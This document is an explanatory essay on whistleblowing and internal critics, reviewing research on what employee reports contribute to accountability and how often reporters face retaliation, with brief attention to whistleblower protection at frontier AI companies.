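# Whistleblowing, internal critics and the loss of accountability in powerful organisations

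## Employees as a check on powerful organisations

Whistleblowers disclose wrongdoing by an organisation they work for or used to work for. Whistleblowing is the most visible way employees act as a check on governments, companies and other powerful bodies. Much of the checking happens earlier and more quietly, when an employee questions a decision in a meeting or declines to sign a document. Employees who object to their organisation's conduct are internal critics, whether or not they make a formal report.

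Researchers have long studied what internal critics contribute and what happens to them. The same questions now apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which may be an official or a whole organisation, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An observer can check whether these conditions are met. People often use "accountability" loosely to mean good conduct, and in that sense nobody could say whether an organisation has more or less of it than before.

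Employees matter to accountability mainly because they may know that their organisation has given a regulator wrong information when the regulator does not. Suppose a company that sells heart valves tells a regulator how many have failed, and the regulator asks why failures rose last year, then decides whether to order a recall. If the company's count leaves out half the failures, the regulator can question the company and judge the case competently and in good faith, and still reach the wrong decision, because it relies on information the company supplied. The technician who kept the original count knows that failures were left out.

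Employees cannot hold an organisation to account on their own. A technician who contacts the regulator has informed a forum, but the company is not held to account unless the forum questions it and it may face consequences. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences because without it the company is only providing information. Consequences may be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as the damage of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum need not impose them itself. Many audit offices can only expose waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency. Publishing information to the general public does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it.

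Outsiders have little information about AI developers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe that most shared information about these companies' practices comes from what the companies choose to disclose. They cite a 2024 index in which 14 large developers scored an average of 47% for openness about risks, 31% for openness about measures against those risks and 15% for openness about effects after release. Because the index measured how much the companies published, even a high score would not have shown that their claims were true. Bommasani and colleagues want outsiders to be able to verify such claims, and they recommend both whistleblower protection and testing by independent researchers. The two are complementary because an outside tester can probe a model for dangerous abilities, but an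 employee is more likely to know if managers shortened the company's own tests.

### Voice, exit and whistleblowing

An employee who objects can try to change the organisation or leave it. The economist Albert Hirschman named these responses voice and exit in 1970. Voice ranges from a remark to a colleague to testimony before a legislature. Employees can report a concern internally, to someone such as a senior manager or the board, or externally, to a regulator, a journalist or another outsider.

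Whistleblowing is one kind of voice. In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the management scholars Near and Miceli define it as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to someone who may be able to do something about them. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025), a review of 34 studies, still uses this definition.

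Under Near and Miceli's definition, a whistleblower is or was a member of the organisation and lacks the authority to stop the practice. A clerk who reports a corrupt contract is therefore a whistleblower, but a chief executive who cancels it is not. The practice can be an act or a failure to act, and the person at fault can be an outsider whom the employer controls. The practice also need not be a crime, because the definition includes "illegitimate" practices. Near and Miceli take this term from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an organisation has authority to do only what its members and society accept as appropriate. What they accept can change over time. Some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, but the practice lost its legitimacy when employees refused to accept the rule.

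Scholars have disagreed about whether internal reports count as whistleblowing. Several writers before 1985 reserved the word for people who went outside the organisation. Jubb, in *Whistleblowing* (1999), later defended a similarly narrow definition, in which whistleblowing is a freely chosen public accusation by an employee who is disloyal to the organisation and discloses to an external party. Near and Miceli included internal reports for two reasons. An employee who reports over a supervisor's head has already challenged the organisation's authority structure, even if nobody outside hears of it. And no one had yet compared internal and external reporters, so excluding the internal ones would have kept researchers from finding out whether they differ.

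In case studies, most corporate whistleblowers thought of themselves as loyal. They reported the problem internally first, and went outside the organisation only after being rebuffed and punished. These cases need some care, because an internal report that works rarely becomes a famous case. This is a good argument for a broad definition of whistleblowing that includes internal reports, since anyone who studies only public accusations will see many cases where internal reporting failed and almost none where it succeeded.

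### Leaks, disagreements and resignations

A leak is an unauthorised release of confidential information. An employee who gives a reporter next year's product plans has leaked without exposing wrongdoing. An employee who reports a bribe through the company's hotline has blown the whistle without leaking, and one who sends proof of a concealed defect to a newspaper has done both.

Motive does not separate the two, since a resentful accountant who exposes a real fraud still meets Near and Miceli's definition. Likewise, the United States Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* does not exclude a federal employee's disclosure because of the motive for making it. Philosophers do consider motive when they ask whether a disclosure was right. Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, which is mainly about classified government information, requires that a disclosure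 rest on adequate evidence, concern the public interest and come from the right kind of intent. Their test of intent is whether the person expects more personal harm than advantage from speaking. They concede that this test gives awkward results, since an informer who acts purely for gain may still expose serious crimes.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that anonymous leakers hide motives that the public should be able to examine, and that they seldom know enough about the context to foresee the effects of a leak. Kumar and Santoro reply that anyone who chooses under uncertainty has partial information, and that an anonymous disclosure with proper evidence is better than silence where the law gives no protection. Sagar's objection is much stronger when the information itself is dangerous, as with intelligence sources, than when an employee reports falsified accounts to an auditor.

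Ordinary disagreement is harder to distinguish from whistleblowing. Near and Miceli do not count an employee as a whistleblower for suggesting improvements to legitimate actions that he or she merely dislikes. But they also hold that illegitimacy depends on the observer's judgement, so an employee who criticises a strategy seems to become a whistleblower on deciding that it is immoral rather than just bad. The United States Code sets a firmer test. It excludes communications about lawful, discretionary policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes that they reveal something worse, such as a violation of law, gross mismanagement or a danger to the public. The belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could share it. Near and Miceli's definition suits a study of why people speak up, because people act on their own beliefs, but the legal test is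 better for deciding whose complaint deserved an answer.

Resigning in protest is exit, and it becomes voice only if the person says why. An engineer who leaves over a safety problem but cites family reasons has not told anyone about the problem. If she says she has lost confidence in the management, she has criticised the company without disclosing a wrongful practice. If she describes the problem to someone who can act on it, she is a whistleblower even after leaving, because the definition includes former members.

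### Three hard cases

Near and Miceli count an internal auditor who reports false invoices as a whistleblower, even though the job requires the report, because superiors may still press for silence. They mention a Defense Department auditor who alleged that he was transferred involuntarily after reporting overcharging for aircraft parts. Jubb would probably exclude such auditors because they have no free choice about reporting and report internally. Edirisinghe and colleagues follow Jubb in calling whistleblowing non-obligatory, yet their review includes a study of internal auditors. The United States Code protects federal staff whose principal job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing, but for disclosures made in the normal course of that job, they must show that a manager acted against them in reprisal.

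Auditors should count as whistleblowers when the question is accountability, because punishing an auditor cuts off information as surely as punishing anyone else. But employers expect audit findings, so a study that pools them with unsolicited accusations against a boss could make punishment look rarer than it is for other employees.

An engineer who reports a lawful product because they believe it will injure people can be a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition, which includes "immoral or illegitimate" practices. Whether the report is a protected disclosure depends on the statute. A disclosure is protected if the law covers its content and recipient, making it unlawful to punish the person who made it. The federal provisions cover a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even where no one has broken a law, but they apply to government employees. Bommasani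 and colleagues note that many existing protections in other sectors centre on violations of the law. They give the example of an AI company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be risky without being illegal. Because the federal provisions require the danger to be "specific", an engineer who has measured how fast a crack grows is in a much stronger position than one who has a general fear that the company is moving too quickly.

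Whether a researcher at an AI company is whistleblowing by talking to an outside safety group depends on what the researcher tells them. Explaining a published testing method exposes no wrongdoing. Revealing that the company skipped a test it had promised to run might, and it would then meet Near and Miceli's definition if the group "may be able to effect action". Like a newspaper, a charity cannot order a company to withdraw a model, but it can alert people with that power. Whether the researcher had permission is a separate matter, on which the two sides may sincerely disagree. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the company alleged a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers called work with outside safety groups part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes'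 *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). A researcher in that position could meet that definition and still have no legal protection because, as Bommasani and colleagues explain, existing laws tend to require whistleblowers to follow an established reporting procedure.

### The argument that organisations lose their critics

Near and Miceli describe whistleblowing as a sequence of four decisions. An observer decides whether an activity is wrong, and then whether to report it. The people in charge decide whether to stop the activity, and whether to punish the person who reported it. They can correct the problem and reward the whistleblower, buy their cooperation, isolate or discredit them, or punish them as an example to others. A widely held worry about powerful organisations extends this sequence to the colleagues who watch and the people who leave.

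1. Insiders supply information about the organisation that outsiders lack.
2. Employers often punish those who speak. Harm done to an employee for raising a concern is retaliation, and it ranges from exclusion to dismissal.
3. The law seldom makes those employees whole, meaning that it seldom restores what they lost.
4. Other employees see what happened and learn to keep quiet. This is the chilling effect.
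5. The employees whom the organisation's conduct troubles most leave first, a pattern called selective exit.
6. Employers shape these departures so that the leavers say little. Such a managed exit may involve a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a person to criticise the employer even with public information. It may also put at risk a person's vested equity, the shares or share rights that he or she has already earned.

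Therefore the organisation faces less criticism over time.

All six premises are empirical, although the claim about the law also depends on what the statutes contain. None is safe to assume, and because each is about how often something happens, a few terrible cases cannot establish it. Silence alone does not show a chilling effect either, because an employee who expects speaking up to change nothing will keep quiet even where nobody has ever suffered for it. Near and Miceli suspected that this expectation deters people more than the prospect of punishment does.

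Some of the premises also conflict. Near and Miceli predicted that employees with good job options elsewhere would be more likely to blow the whistle, because they depend less on their employer, and that managers would be less free to retaliate against employees who were hard to replace. If so, the people best able to leave are also best able to stay and object, and selective exit is far from inevitable. Leaving can even increase criticism, since a former employee no longer has a job to protect. The argument therefore needs its claim about managed exits, because without it, critics who left might keep objecting from outside.

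Even if all six premises were true, they would not establish the conclusion. New recruits might raise as many objections as the people who left. Criticism might also fall because the organisation had stopped doing what people objected to, which would be an improvement. Finally, less criticism weakens accountability, in Bovens's sense, only if regulators, auditors and outside testers do not make up for the lost information.

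There is less research on what happens after an employee reports wrongdoing than the famous cases suggest. Of the 34 studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed, 31 took only the whistleblower's perspective, two looked at the accused people or organisations, and one looked at other parties such as co-workers. Twenty studies had participants only from the United States, and six more had participants from the United States and elsewhere. Most of what researchers know about retaliation therefore comes from whistleblowers, and largely from the United States.

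## What internal reports contribute

The worry that organisations lose their critics rests on the claim that insiders supply information outsiders lack. Most of the evidence on this claim concerns fraud, because frauds end in lawsuits and investigations that researchers can count.

### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. The cases came from shareholder class actions against companies with at least $750 million in assets, excluding suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. Settlements almost never included an admission of wrongdoing, so some cases may have been negligence rather than fraud. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first brought the problem to light.

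In 64 cases the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and financial analysts about 14%. The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, 7%.

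Employees lead the short sellers by only about four cases, and they exposed just 12% or so of all 216 frauds. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%.

These figures probably understate what employees contributed. Dyck and colleagues credited a journalist whenever a story named no source, and they admit that an employee may have secretly tipped off the person they credited. They also looked only for whoever started the exposure, so the 17% excludes employees who supplied crucial details once a scandal was under way. For example, they credited the Enron case to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, although the press had called Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, the whistleblower.

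Dyck and colleagues also tested whether inside knowledge made people more likely to expose fraud. Groups without direct access to a company's private information were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a given fraud. But the effect was indistinguishable from zero when larger cases were given more weight, perhaps because outsiders will pay to investigate large frauds. Inside access alone was not enough, since auditors also had it and exposed fewer frauds than short sellers did. Incentives also seem to matter. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere.

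Employees look more important in the frauds that professional investigators handle. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its certified examiners had investigated since January 2024. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so their tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the frauds, and more if some of the anonymous tips came from staff. Tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition since 1996.

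In most of these cases, however, the employer was the victim. About 90% involved someone stealing or misusing the employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. A company has good reason to want to know about theft, but its directors may not want to hear that they have overstated its profits. The cases that Dyck and colleagues studied are more relevant to accountability, because the alleged wrongdoers were the company's own managers.

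### Companies that use their hotlines more

Neither study covers the many reports that never lead to a public scandal or a fraud investigation. The accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records of such reports, without names or text, from NAVEX, a company that sells hotline systems. The records covered more than 900 listed companies. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) compares how actively employees used each system with the company's later legal troubles. An increase in use of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies differ, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower settlement amounts the next year. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. According to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*,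 a later version of the study covered nearly two million reports and also found fewer government fines.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits. If busier hotlines mainly reflected more wrongdoing, that wrongdoing should also have led to more lawsuits. They also found no evidence that these companies had more reports made to regulators. They conclude that all companies have problems and that the number of internal reports mostly reflects how well managers hear about them.

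Stubben and Welch's results are good evidence against treating a high number of reports as a bad sign, but much weaker evidence that reports prevent lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines more were also older and more profitable, and among the larger companies, those with weak corporate governance were less likely to be active users. Careful managers might both promote a hotline and avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons. Stubben and Welch also found that companies showing more signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less, but the cause is similarly unclear. The hotlines may have discouraged manipulation, or managers who manipulate earnings may prefer a hotline that receives few reports.

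An internal report also helps a company only if someone acts on it. In 2016 employees of MiMedx, an American company, told corporate officials about "channel stuffing", a way of inflating sales by shipping customers more than they need. According to Audit Analytics, the company denied the allegations and sued two of the employees. An internal investigation later confirmed misconduct, and MiMedx had to correct its accounts. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) reports a laboratory experiment on systems that punished misconduct mildly and hesitantly. The paper describes such punishment as usual in practice and warns that these systems can create a false impression of compliance.

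### Financial reporting after an allegation

Whistleblowing may also change how managers behave afterwards. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, found that after an employee's allegation, companies misreported less and avoided tax less aggressively than comparison companies. The difference lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation. The sample was 317 large listed companies whose employees had complained of retaliation to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2003 and 2010 (Newswise, *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*). OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, also handles retaliation complaints from employees who report accounting fraud. Wilde's explanation is that after a complaint, managers realise regulators may look at them more closely.

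According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, the companies in the sample were significantly more likely than others to have misreported before the complaint. This suggests that many of the employees had noticed real problems. But companies at an unusually bad point often improve anyway, so part of the later improvement might have happened without a whistleblower. The sample also leaves out everyone who reported a problem but never filed a retaliation complaint. Wilde therefore studied allegations that had already reached a government agency, which may frighten managers much more than a message to the company hotline.

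Lee's research at the University of Chicago used a stronger design. Between 1987 and 2010, some American states passed laws that reward people who report fraud affecting the investments of state pension funds. A company became exposed to such a law if the state's pension fund owned its shares. Because the states acted at different times, Lee could compare newly exposed companies with others. Exposure reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. Legislatures chose the dates, so the result is less likely to reflect differences in how well companies were run. It shows that the threat of a report to outsiders can deter fraud even if nobody makes a report.

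### Mistaken and self-interested critics

Employers object that some critics are wrong and others want revenge. Rodrigues (2022) observes that legal protection can shield a sincere whistleblower but also help a vengeful former employee, and asks how much whistleblowing would be optimal. The question resembles the one in criminal law about how many guilty people a court should let go to avoid convicting an innocent one. An accusation can harm an innocent manager, and an investigation takes time even when it clears everyone.

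Hotline records give some idea of how often reports hold up. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators substantiated 44% of reports, meaning that they found support for the allegation. At that rate, an organisation has to look into about nine reports to confirm four problems. The rate varied widely by subject:

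| Type of report | Share substantiated in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% |
| Global trade | 56% |
| Workplace conduct (median, past five years) | 38–40% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

An unsubstantiated report is not necessarily false. The investigator may have lacked evidence, and the investigation is usually run by the employer, which may not want to confirm the allegation. This matters most for retaliation, where confirming a report means finding that the organisation mistreated someone for speaking up. The 16% rate could mean that many of these complaints are mistaken or that employers judge them too harshly, and we cannot tell which from the figures. The high rate for imminent threats is encouraging for safety reports, although a blocked fire exit is much easier to confirm than a prediction that a new product will cause harm in five years.

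An accusation can be true even if the accuser has something to gain. In 29% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues knew the employee's name, the employee also sued for wrongful dismissal. The researchers could not tell whether the company had fired the employee for reporting internally or the employee had gone public in revenge. Another motive, in 35% of these cases, was to avoid legal liability for the fraud. All these accusations still led to lawsuits that survived the courts and the researchers' checks. Because the study included only accusations that succeeded, it does not show how reliable resentful employees are in general.

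Famous cases mislead in the same way, because people remember the employee who was right about Enron but seldom hear of one who spent a year pursuing an innocent accountant. Quiet successes are overlooked too. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that a fraud caught early enough does not enter their data, nor does one that is never caught. Hotline records are a better guide because they include reports that came to nothing. But most of the useful information in them may come from a few serious reports, which an average substantiation rate does not reveal.

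### Whether outsiders would find out anyway

The best evidence that others can do the work of internal critics comes from the years after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made auditors more independent of the managers they audit, and new auditing standards gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. According to Dyck and colleagues, the auditors' share of externally exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24%, and the SEC's from 5% to 10%. The employees' share fell from 18% to 13%, though this could be simply because auditors found more. Outside monitors can evidently do much better when the law gives them clearer duties and stronger reasons to look.

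Other outsiders contributed much less. Plaintiffs' law firms exposed only 3% of the frauds in that study, although they may help to punish wrongdoers once someone else has found the problem. Competitors gave 2% of the tips in the cases that ACFE collected. Customers gave 21%, but they see mainly what reaches them.

Many outside monitors also depend on insiders. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of a large accounting firm, who described an audit as resting on "information that the company itself provides". *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) reports that tips trigger about 22% of OSHA's inspections. OSHA begins most inspections without a tip, but it lacks the resources to visit every workplace, and tips help it choose where to inspect.

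Insiders can be useful even when a regulator already knows about a case. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) found that in cases with a whistleblower, regulators began enforcement more quickly, companies received higher penalties and guilty executives received longer prison sentences. One of the researchers explains in ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) that much of the benefit comes after an investigation has begun. An employee can tell investigators which documents matter and what a manager meant by an ambiguous email. Worse frauds may attract more whistleblowers, which could explain some of the difference in penalties. Even so, it makes more sense to treat employees and regulators as partners than as substitutes. Dyck and colleagues take a similar view, that American fraud detection relies on market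 actors who "complement each other".

### What an organisation loses when reports stop

Losing internal reports probably matters most because organisations then find problems later. In ACFE's cases, frauds caught within six months cost a median of $40,000, while those that lasted more than five years cost $1,115,000. Organisations with a formal reporting channel lost a median of $100,000 and found the fraud after 11 months, while those without one lost $150,000 and took 17 months. Organisations with reporting channels probably also have better accounting controls, so the channels probably don't explain the whole difference.

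Without internal reports, wrongdoers would also have less to fear. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) examined the first leak of customer data from a bank in a tax haven. After the leak, customers suddenly withdrew deposits from tax havens, and banks known to help with tax evasion lost market value. The most heavily involved banks lost the most, and banks with no known ties to evasion lost nothing, so a general fall in bank shares is unlikely to explain the result.

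Research on workplace safety suggests that people can be hurt when workers stop complaining. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* concludes that deterring workers' complaints makes workplaces less safe. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) conclude in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* that protecting workers from retaliatory dismissal makes workplaces safer.

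The studies of hotlines and fraud detection show that employees often know things that outsiders need, but this evidence cannot provide a reliable estimate of how much harm a particular organisation would suffer if its own critics stopped speaking up. The researchers compared companies that differed in many ways besides how much their employees reported. They could count lawsuits and known frauds, but not the accidents and frauds that timely warnings prevented.

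When employees stay silent, it is also harder to tell how an organisation is doing. In NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, an article by Stubben and Welch, compliance officers say that many executive teams aimed for zero reports. Managers can easily reach that goal by not telling employees that the hotline exists, or by making them uncomfortable about using it. At the median rate NAVEX found in 2025, a company with 10,000 employees would receive 165 reports a year. If the number fell to 20, the board could not tell from the count whether the company had fixed its problems or its employees had stopped reporting them.

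## What happens to people who report

Published estimates of how often employers retaliate against whistleblowers range from about one in five cases to nearly all. Both supporters and critics of the claim that employers often punish those who speak up can therefore cite an estimate in their favour. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers counted different groups of people.

Suppose 1,000 employees of an agency witness wrongdoing. Of these, 600 report it, the agency identifies 300 of the reporters, and managers punish 100 of those 300. The retaliation rate is then 10% among all witnesses, 17% among those who reported, and 33% among those the agency identified. The 33% rate is the most useful to an employee who expects managers to learn her name, and the 17% rate is the most useful to one who cannot tell whether they will. The 10% rate is of little use to either, because it includes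 the 400 witnesses who did not report.

### Surveys of whole workforces

The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) compares surveys of American federal employees from 1992 and 2010. The Board, an independent agency that hears appeals from these employees, surveyed random samples of them and received more than 13,000 responses in 1992 and more than 40,000 in 2010. In 2010, 11% had seen or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity at their agency during the past year. About 65% of these witnesses told somebody, although some told only a colleague or a relative. Of those who reported, 43% said their identity had become known. Of those identified, 36% said management had carried out or threatened a reprisal, almost the same as the 37% in 1992.

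Assuming that managers punished only people they had identified, the survey yields nearly the same three rates as the invented agency:

| People counted | Invented agency | Federal employees, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| All witnesses | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone who reported | 17% | 15% |
| Reporters whose identity came out | 33% | 36% |

The federal column includes threats, and the rate is much lower without them. On another question in the same survey, 22% of the identified employees said they had received an actual reprisal, 44% said nothing had happened to them, and 7% said management had given them credit.

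About 400 people in the 2010 survey reported a reprisal or a threat. Of these, 64% said colleagues or managers had shunned them, and 54% described verbal harassment. Half said they had received a poor performance appraisal, and 39% said they had missed a promotion. The 9% who said their agency had fired them puzzled the Board, because it had surveyed only current employees. These people must have got their jobs back or found new ones in government. The survey missed anyone who was fired and did not return to government, so it probably understates the most severe retaliation.

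Employees' own accounts may overstate the milder kinds of retaliation. An employee who gets a bad appraisal after making a report cannot know the manager's reasons, and the Board suggests that some managers explained their decisions badly. Some employees may also have counted unpleasantness that the law does not treat as retaliation. But the officials who receive such reports thought the danger was real. The Board asked the offices of inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, what they would tell someone they cared about who was considering a disclosure to them. Many would have encouraged it, but most added a warning about the possible consequences.

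Changes over time are hard to judge because the surveys asked different questions. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reports that about one in five identified reporters had described a reprisal or threat in 1980, so the rate seems to have risen before 1992 and then stayed level. The Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* gives a separate measure, based on employees' perceptions, in which reprisal for whistleblowing rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016. This is the only measure available for both years, and it nearly doubled. Comparing the 14.3% with the 36% for 2010, which comes from a different measure, would wrongly suggest that reprisals had fallen by more than half.

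Australian researchers found a lower rate in a project called Whistling While They Work. They sent questionnaires to 23,000 public servants in 118 agencies in 2006 and 2007, and 7,663 replied, according to Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission (2007). Smith and Brown (2008), in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, analysed the answers of 877 people who had reported matters of public interest, such as corruption, when it was not their job to do so. Of these, 22% said that managers or co-workers had treated them badly as a result. The most common answer, given by 46%, was that neither group had treated them differently. The 877 include people who kept their identity secret, so the 22% should be compared with the federal figure of 15%.

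Employers varied widely around the average of 22%. In some Australian agencies almost no whistleblowers said that management had treated them badly, while in others up to 46% did. Across the whole sample, 18% of whistleblowers complained of bad treatment by managers and 9% of bad treatment by co-workers, although the officials who handled reports tended to believe that co-workers were more often responsible.

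Like the American survey, the Australian one missed everybody who had left. Smith and Brown estimated how much this could change the result, using figures from Queensland, where departures over two years equalled 6.4% of the workforce. They assumed that leavers were twice as likely as other staff to be whistleblowers, and that employers had treated all of these whistleblowers badly. For every 1,000 staff, this adds about 15 ill-treated whistleblowers to the 26 already in the survey. The rate of bad treatment rises from 22% to about 31%, so most whistleblowers would still have escaped it even on these deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

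*Clean as a whistle* (Brown et al., 2019) covers the second round of the project, a survey of 17,778 people at 46 public and private organisations in Australia and New Zealand. Of the 5,055 who had reported wrongdoing, 42% said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly, almost double the rate in the first round. However, IBAC, Victoria's anti-corruption commission, says that mistreatment in the public sector appears to have changed little in the decade between the surveys.

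The two surveys counted different people. The 22% excludes employees who complained only about their own treatment at work, such as an unfair transfer, while the 42% includes them. There were many such employees. When the researchers sorted 3,803 reporters by type of concern, only 676 had raised a purely public-interest matter. About a quarter of the reporters in the second survey were describing a previous employer, so it included many of the leavers whom the first had missed.

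An even higher figure comes from the second survey, in which 82% of people who reported wrongdoing suffered some repercussion. This covers more than retaliation, though newspapers could easily mistake it for a retaliation rate. The most common repercussion was stress, which may come from discovering the wrongdoing or waiting for an investigation, even if nobody punishes the person who reported it. About 49% experienced at least one formal repercussion, such as a poor appraisal, a lost promotion or dismissal.

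Brown and colleagues also provide a rare check on whether whistleblowers exaggerate. They asked 3,604 managers and governance staff, such as auditors and compliance officers, about the most serious case they knew of in which somebody else had raised a concern. These respondents said the reporter was treated badly in 34% of cases, compared with 42% in reporters' own accounts. The gap is fairly small, and the managers and governance staff had some reason to make their organisation look good, which suggests that reporters were not inventing most of their complaints. The organisations that took part were probably more committed than most to handling reports well, so rates elsewhere may be higher.

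The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, which surveys employees in many countries, gives a slightly higher rate. In its 2023 edition, 46% of those who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation, the same as in 2020, according to Jaeger. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) states that the survey measures retaliation as employees perceive it. In an earlier edition, the rate ranged from 29% in China to 74% in India, according to PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey*. India also had the highest share of witnesses who reported, at 82%. The Indian figure may therefore include many people who would have kept quiet in another country, so the gap between the two rates does not show how much more dangerous the same report is in India.

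### Advice lines and famous cases

Retaliation rates are even higher in studies of people who sought help. Public Concern at Work, a British charity, ran a telephone advice line for employees who had seen wrongdoing. The charity and the University of Greenwich coded the notes of 1,000 calls from 2009 and 2010 and published the results as *Whistleblowing*. Among callers who described how management had responded to their first report, 33% had suffered formal punishment short of dismissal, such as demotion or suspension, and 24% had lost their jobs.

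These percentages leave out most of the 1,000 callers, because only 399 mentioned any response from management, good or bad. Even if all 399 were describing a first report, the 24% would be about 96 people, or 11% of the 868 callers who had raised their concern. The Greenwich study concludes that two-thirds of whistleblowers had no negative response from management.

Callers were also at different stages when they rang. Some had only just noticed a problem, and their employers might have punished them after the call. The charity learned the final outcome in just 62 cases, and in 85% of these the whistleblower was still struggling. People whose problem has gone away have little reason to ring an advice line again, so the 62 probably fared worse than the rest.

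Studies that recruit people because they are whistleblowers find the highest rates of harm. *Victimisation of whistleblowers* (2018), published by the Australian Institute of Criminology, draws on interviews with 36 whistleblowers and concludes that almost all experience harm. Smith and Brown saw the same effect in their own project, where whistleblowers who volunteered for a separate survey had generally had worse experiences than those who answered the general questionnaire. They point out that people are less likely to volunteer once the episode is no longer a large part of their lives.

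In the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, 82% of the employees who exposed a fraud and were publicly named said that their employer had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities. Employees exposed only about 26 of those frauds, so the figure is based on a couple of dozen people at most, all of whom had accused large companies and become known to the press.

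*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and range from fraud to unsafe engineering. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, depending on whether unclear cases are counted as retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30% of the whistleblowers, and at least four received death threats.

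The 30 cases were randomly sampled from lists that are not typical of whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the lists include only famous cases in which the disclosure succeeded. Just 13% of the people in the sample sought anonymity, perhaps because a story with a named hero gets more coverage. Fewer than 1% of whistleblowers end up going to the media, according to Griffith University, which led the Australian research.

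Retaliation also makes a case more likely to become famous, because a dismissal gives journalists a story and may lead to a public lawsuit. Suppose employers punish 200 out of 1,000 people who report wrongdoing. If one in ten of those punished becomes well known, but only one in fifty of the others, the public hears of 20 people who were punished and 16 who were not. The retaliation rate among famous whistleblowers is then 56%, although the true rate is 20%. The chances in this example are invented, but they show how a list like the one Beri and Baker used could arise even if four-fifths of employers behaved well.

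The surveys of whole workforces are therefore the best test of the premise. In most of them, between about 15% and 46% of people who reported wrongdoing described retaliation or bad treatment, although the share reached 74% in India. These rates are high enough to worry anyone thinking of speaking up, and they support the premise, but not the stronger belief that whistleblowing nearly always ruins the person who reports.

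### What makes retaliation more likely

Reporting a powerful wrongdoer is especially risky. Brown and colleagues tested which features of a case were associated with bad treatment by management, in separate analyses of answers from 2,373 reporters and 675 cases described by managers and governance staff. The seniority of the wrongdoers was the strongest predictor in both analyses. Reporters generally felt that their treatment by management was slightly better than neutral when they had reported ordinary employees, but fairly bad when they had reported senior managers.

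Sally McDow was head of compliance for a division of a large Australian energy company when, by her account, other managers asked her to falsify audit findings about environmental and legal risks. She reported this to her superiors. When the board asked for an investigation, several senior people implicated in the cover-up received important roles in it. Outside experts later substantiated most of what she had said, but the company dismissed her. She took legal action, and the company settled in 2017 after 18 months.

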